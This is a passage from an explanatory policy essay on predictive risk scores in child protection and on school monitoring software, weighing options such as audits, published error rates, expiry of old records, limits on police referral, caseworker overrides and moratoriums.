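If Allegheny's staff closed half of the referrals they were free to close in 2017, a 5% sample of those closed referrals would contain about 300. At two hours each, reviewing them would take 600 hours, or about a third of a full-time job. But if 120 of the closed referrals involved a child in serious danger, the sample would include only about six. The advocate could estimate how often the agency closes such referrals but would not find most of the children. They might find more by concentrating on cases where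 the screener and the score disagreed.

The main objection is that another official would read private records about families whom the agency had decided to leave alone. The advocate would also know little more than the screener did. A second look at the report about the eight-year-old in Louisville, Kentucky, might have led to a visit a year before she nearly died, but a 5% sample would probably have missed it.

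Once a case reaches court, the child already has a representative. Giving that person the score's inputs would take little effort and would let someone other than the parents argue that the score is too high or too low.

### Testing the tools and publishing their errors

Conrad wants agencies to audit AI systems for fairness before using them and regularly afterwards. EFF would allow automated tools only for uses that do not determine people's rights, and only with independent audits. At the UN General Assembly, UNICEF joined a wider effort to build a global system for evaluating AI, which it describes in *Putting children at the centre of independent AI evaluation* (2026).

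The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it adopted its tool after a multi-year process that included validation, ethical review and independent evaluation, but the tool displayed wrong scores after launch.

Even a good audit cannot predict how staff will respond to a score. Only a randomized trial revealed the increase in foster care in Northampton County. But such trials are slow. An agency that receives reports about 500 children a year would need more than nine years to match the size of the larger Colorado trial, so small agencies would have to run trials together.

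A trial may also withhold a useful tool from children in the comparison group, though nobody knows whether the tool is useful until the trial is over.

Agencies and vendors could also publish error rates for each group. A report by members of Congress on four school monitoring vendors found that the companies did not know whether their software disproportionately targeted marginalized students. According to *Members of Congress Release New Report on Risks of Student Activity Monitoring*, the report recommended that the federal government look for ways to track the effects on protected groups. Error rates are difficult to calculate when schools have no record of who belongs to a group. For example, someone calculating a false alarm rate for gay students has to know which students are gay, and students have good reason to keep that from their school. Researchers could use anonymous surveys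 instead.

Child protection agencies usually record race, but a single overall figure can mislead. Oregon's overall balance figure improved even as false alarms became more common for Black children, an increase that was visible only in the separate rates for each group.

### Limits on old and sensitive records

HRDAG, a group of human rights statisticians who worked on the 2023 audit of Allegheny's tool, objects to variables that mark a family permanently. Its *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) gives the example of past use of county mental health programs for conditions such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Some parents and caseworkers want to exclude more data. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes seven workshops with 35 people who had been through the child welfare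 system or worked in or around it. Ten said that models should not use demographic data or ZIP codes. One parent thought it unfair to judge her by how many of her neighbors had had a case.

Such a limit could exclude relevant information, because a parent's health can affect a child's safety. A mother's current drinking may matter a great deal, for example, but a caller or investigator can report it without a ten-year-old treatment record. Dropping the permanent variables had little effect on the accuracy of Allegheny's model or on its racial gap, so the limit would mainly benefit individual families with old records. Agencies would still need data on race to test for bias, even if they kept it out of the score.

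Expiry dates would deal with a related problem. In Global Issues' *Digital Child’s Play* (2021), Jasmina Byrne, then UNICEF's policy chief for global insights, warns that profiling can put a child "in a certain bucket" and affect the education she gets later. An agency could delete records after a fixed time or let their influence fade. If a record's weight halved every three years, then:

weight after t years = original weight × ½^(t ÷ 3)

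After nine years, a record with an original weight of 0.7 would raise the odds of removal by about 9% instead of doubling them.

Deleting old records could make a model less accurate, as erasing unfounded reports may have done in Illinois. Developers should test how quickly each kind of record loses its predictive value. A school could remove alerts from a student's file at the end of the year unless it had opened a case, but it would need to keep a sealed copy because auditors need old alerts to count mistakes and students may need them to sue.

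### Using scores only to offer help

Some workshop participants suggested using scores to decide who gets services first, and Conrad wants AI to help agencies identify needs such as housing and child care. A wrong score in these uses would usually do less harm than one used at the hotline.

Other workshop participants worried that this would bring more families under scrutiny. One caseworker said that people with more contact with official systems "are the ones who get reported on constantly". Allegheny's Hello Baby program has this problem because its visitors must report any maltreatment they see. The county could have a separate health agency run the program, but it could not reasonably tell visitors to ignore physical abuse.

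A rule that allowed the score to be used only for offering voluntary help would also deny it to hotline staff, including teams like those in Colorado whose access to it seems to have prevented some injuries. Such a rule would do little for a child whose parents refuse all help.

Two participants instead proposed software for teachers, doctors and others who must report suspected abuse. It would suggest whether to call the hotline or contact an organization that could help the family. Parents who had run out of food might then get help instead of an investigation. But if the software wrongly advised against a report, the agency might never hear about a child in danger.

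### Keeping most school alerts from the police

Brookings' *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* warns that collecting more data about students can involve the police too early or unfairly. A district could send alerts to a counselor and allow staff to call the police only if someone seems to be in immediate danger. It would also have to pay someone to answer the phone at night, because Gaggle may call the police itself if nobody at the school responds.

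The best objection is that the police can find out more easily whether a student has access to a gun. A counselor could ask them that question without requesting an arrest, but she cannot control what they do once they know about a threat.

A school policy alone would not have protected the 13-year-old in Fairview, Tennessee, because state law at the time required schools to report threats. Police involvement can fall while monitoring continues. In polling by CDT (2024), fewer students and teachers than the year before knew of incidents reported to the police, though discomfort with monitoring had grown.

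### Giving staff the power and time to disagree

Five workshop participants said that agencies should not fully automate their decisions. One also asked whether a caseworker who overrides the tool is introducing "a form of bias in itself". Overrides can introduce bias if workers give some families the benefit of the doubt more readily than others. Agencies could check for this by recording the reason for each override and comparing the results by race.

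Caseworkers also feared blame. One imagined a child dying after she had disagreed with a high score, and someone then pointing to that score. Nobody is likely to blame her in the same way for an unnecessary investigation. Allegheny's rules also favor investigation, since they make it harder to close a high-risk referral than to investigate a low-risk one. The county could require a written reason in both cases and protect workers whose reasons were sound at the time.

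Giving Allegheny's screeners ten more minutes for each referral they are free to close would require roughly one more full-time employee. The expense could be worthwhile because screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its scores were wrong, though their freedom to disagree also lets them ignore correct warnings.

### Pausing or banning the models

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that child protection agencies should not use predictive models at all. Some governments have stopped projects before launch. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organized to block an algorithm for identifying children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system. According to EFF, California spent $195,273 developing a child welfare model and abandoned it in 2019, partly because of concerns about racial equity.

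A ban on scoring costs little money and is much easier to enforce than a rule about how much weight to give a score. But staff still have to make the same decisions by another method, such as Oregon's checklist, which may be no better.

A moratorium could be lifted if new evidence supported scoring, but it would have to exempt trials so that the evidence could be collected. It should also distinguish between uses. Banning hotline scores might leave some children less protected, as the Colorado results suggest, whereas nobody has shown that Pasco County's list of possible future criminals protected anyone.

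### What parents, caseworkers and young people ask for

Of the 32 workshop participants who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, eight were neutral and five agreed. The researchers recruited many of the participants through their own contacts and an organization for parents, so these numbers do not represent parents or caseworkers in general. Even so, many participants who worked in child protection shared the parents' doubts.

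Their main demands were strict rules on what agencies may do with the models, better evaluation and a share in the decisions, including whether to use a model at all. Greater transparency was less of a priority. Several wanted the models to include data on the agencies. The director of a private agency, who had grown up in foster care, argued that if a family has six past cases, the system has failed six times to help it. Allegheny's model uses past cases only to estimate the family's risk.

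Many participants would rather give the money spent on such tools to families. The developers of Allegheny's tool received more than $1 million, or a little over $60 for each referral the county received in 2017, so it would have provided little as direct support. Parents and staff did not hold uniformly opposing views on the wider system. All four participants in one workshop, who worked in the field, favored abolishing it, while several parents who strongly criticized it wanted a smaller, reformed one.

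The workshops excluded anyone under 18 and included few people who had been in foster care. Evidence on what young people think of school monitoring is somewhat better. *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity* (Burke, Triplett and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 529 people from October 2019. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support for such monitoring was 3.8 among people aged 18 to 22, and between 4.8 and 4.9 among parents, teachers and administrators. The young adults held the most polarized views. Supporters mostly mentioned safety, while opponents doubted that monitoring worked and feared that it would invade privacy, discriminate and damage trust between students and schools. But the young adults were 21 on average, and the survey asked about public social media posts rather than school accounts.

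*Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk*, a study of a tool for identifying students at risk of suicide, included high school students as participants. They and school staff were concerned about confidentiality and whether the tool suited the school's culture. Students in Durham also cared about confidentiality during the trial of Gaggle there.

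The third edition of UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and Children* (2025) covers systems that affect children, even those not designed for children to use, so it would apply to a hotline score. Its ten requirements include privacy, fairness, and transparency and accountability toward children. UNICEF drew on a study with children and caregivers in twelve countries, but it acknowledges that children still have little influence on how AI develops. On December 1, 2026, its head, Catherine Russell, called for stronger government oversight of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *UNICEF chief urges tighter AI regulation to protect children* (2026).

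UNICEF's *From principles to practice* reports that participants in one discussion were unsure how to involve children safely and asked whether consulting caregivers could reduce the risks. In child protection, the caregiver may be the person the child needs protection from, though consulting caregivers might work for a homework app. An agency could start by consulting young adults who recently left foster care and others who were the subject of reports it closed when they were children.
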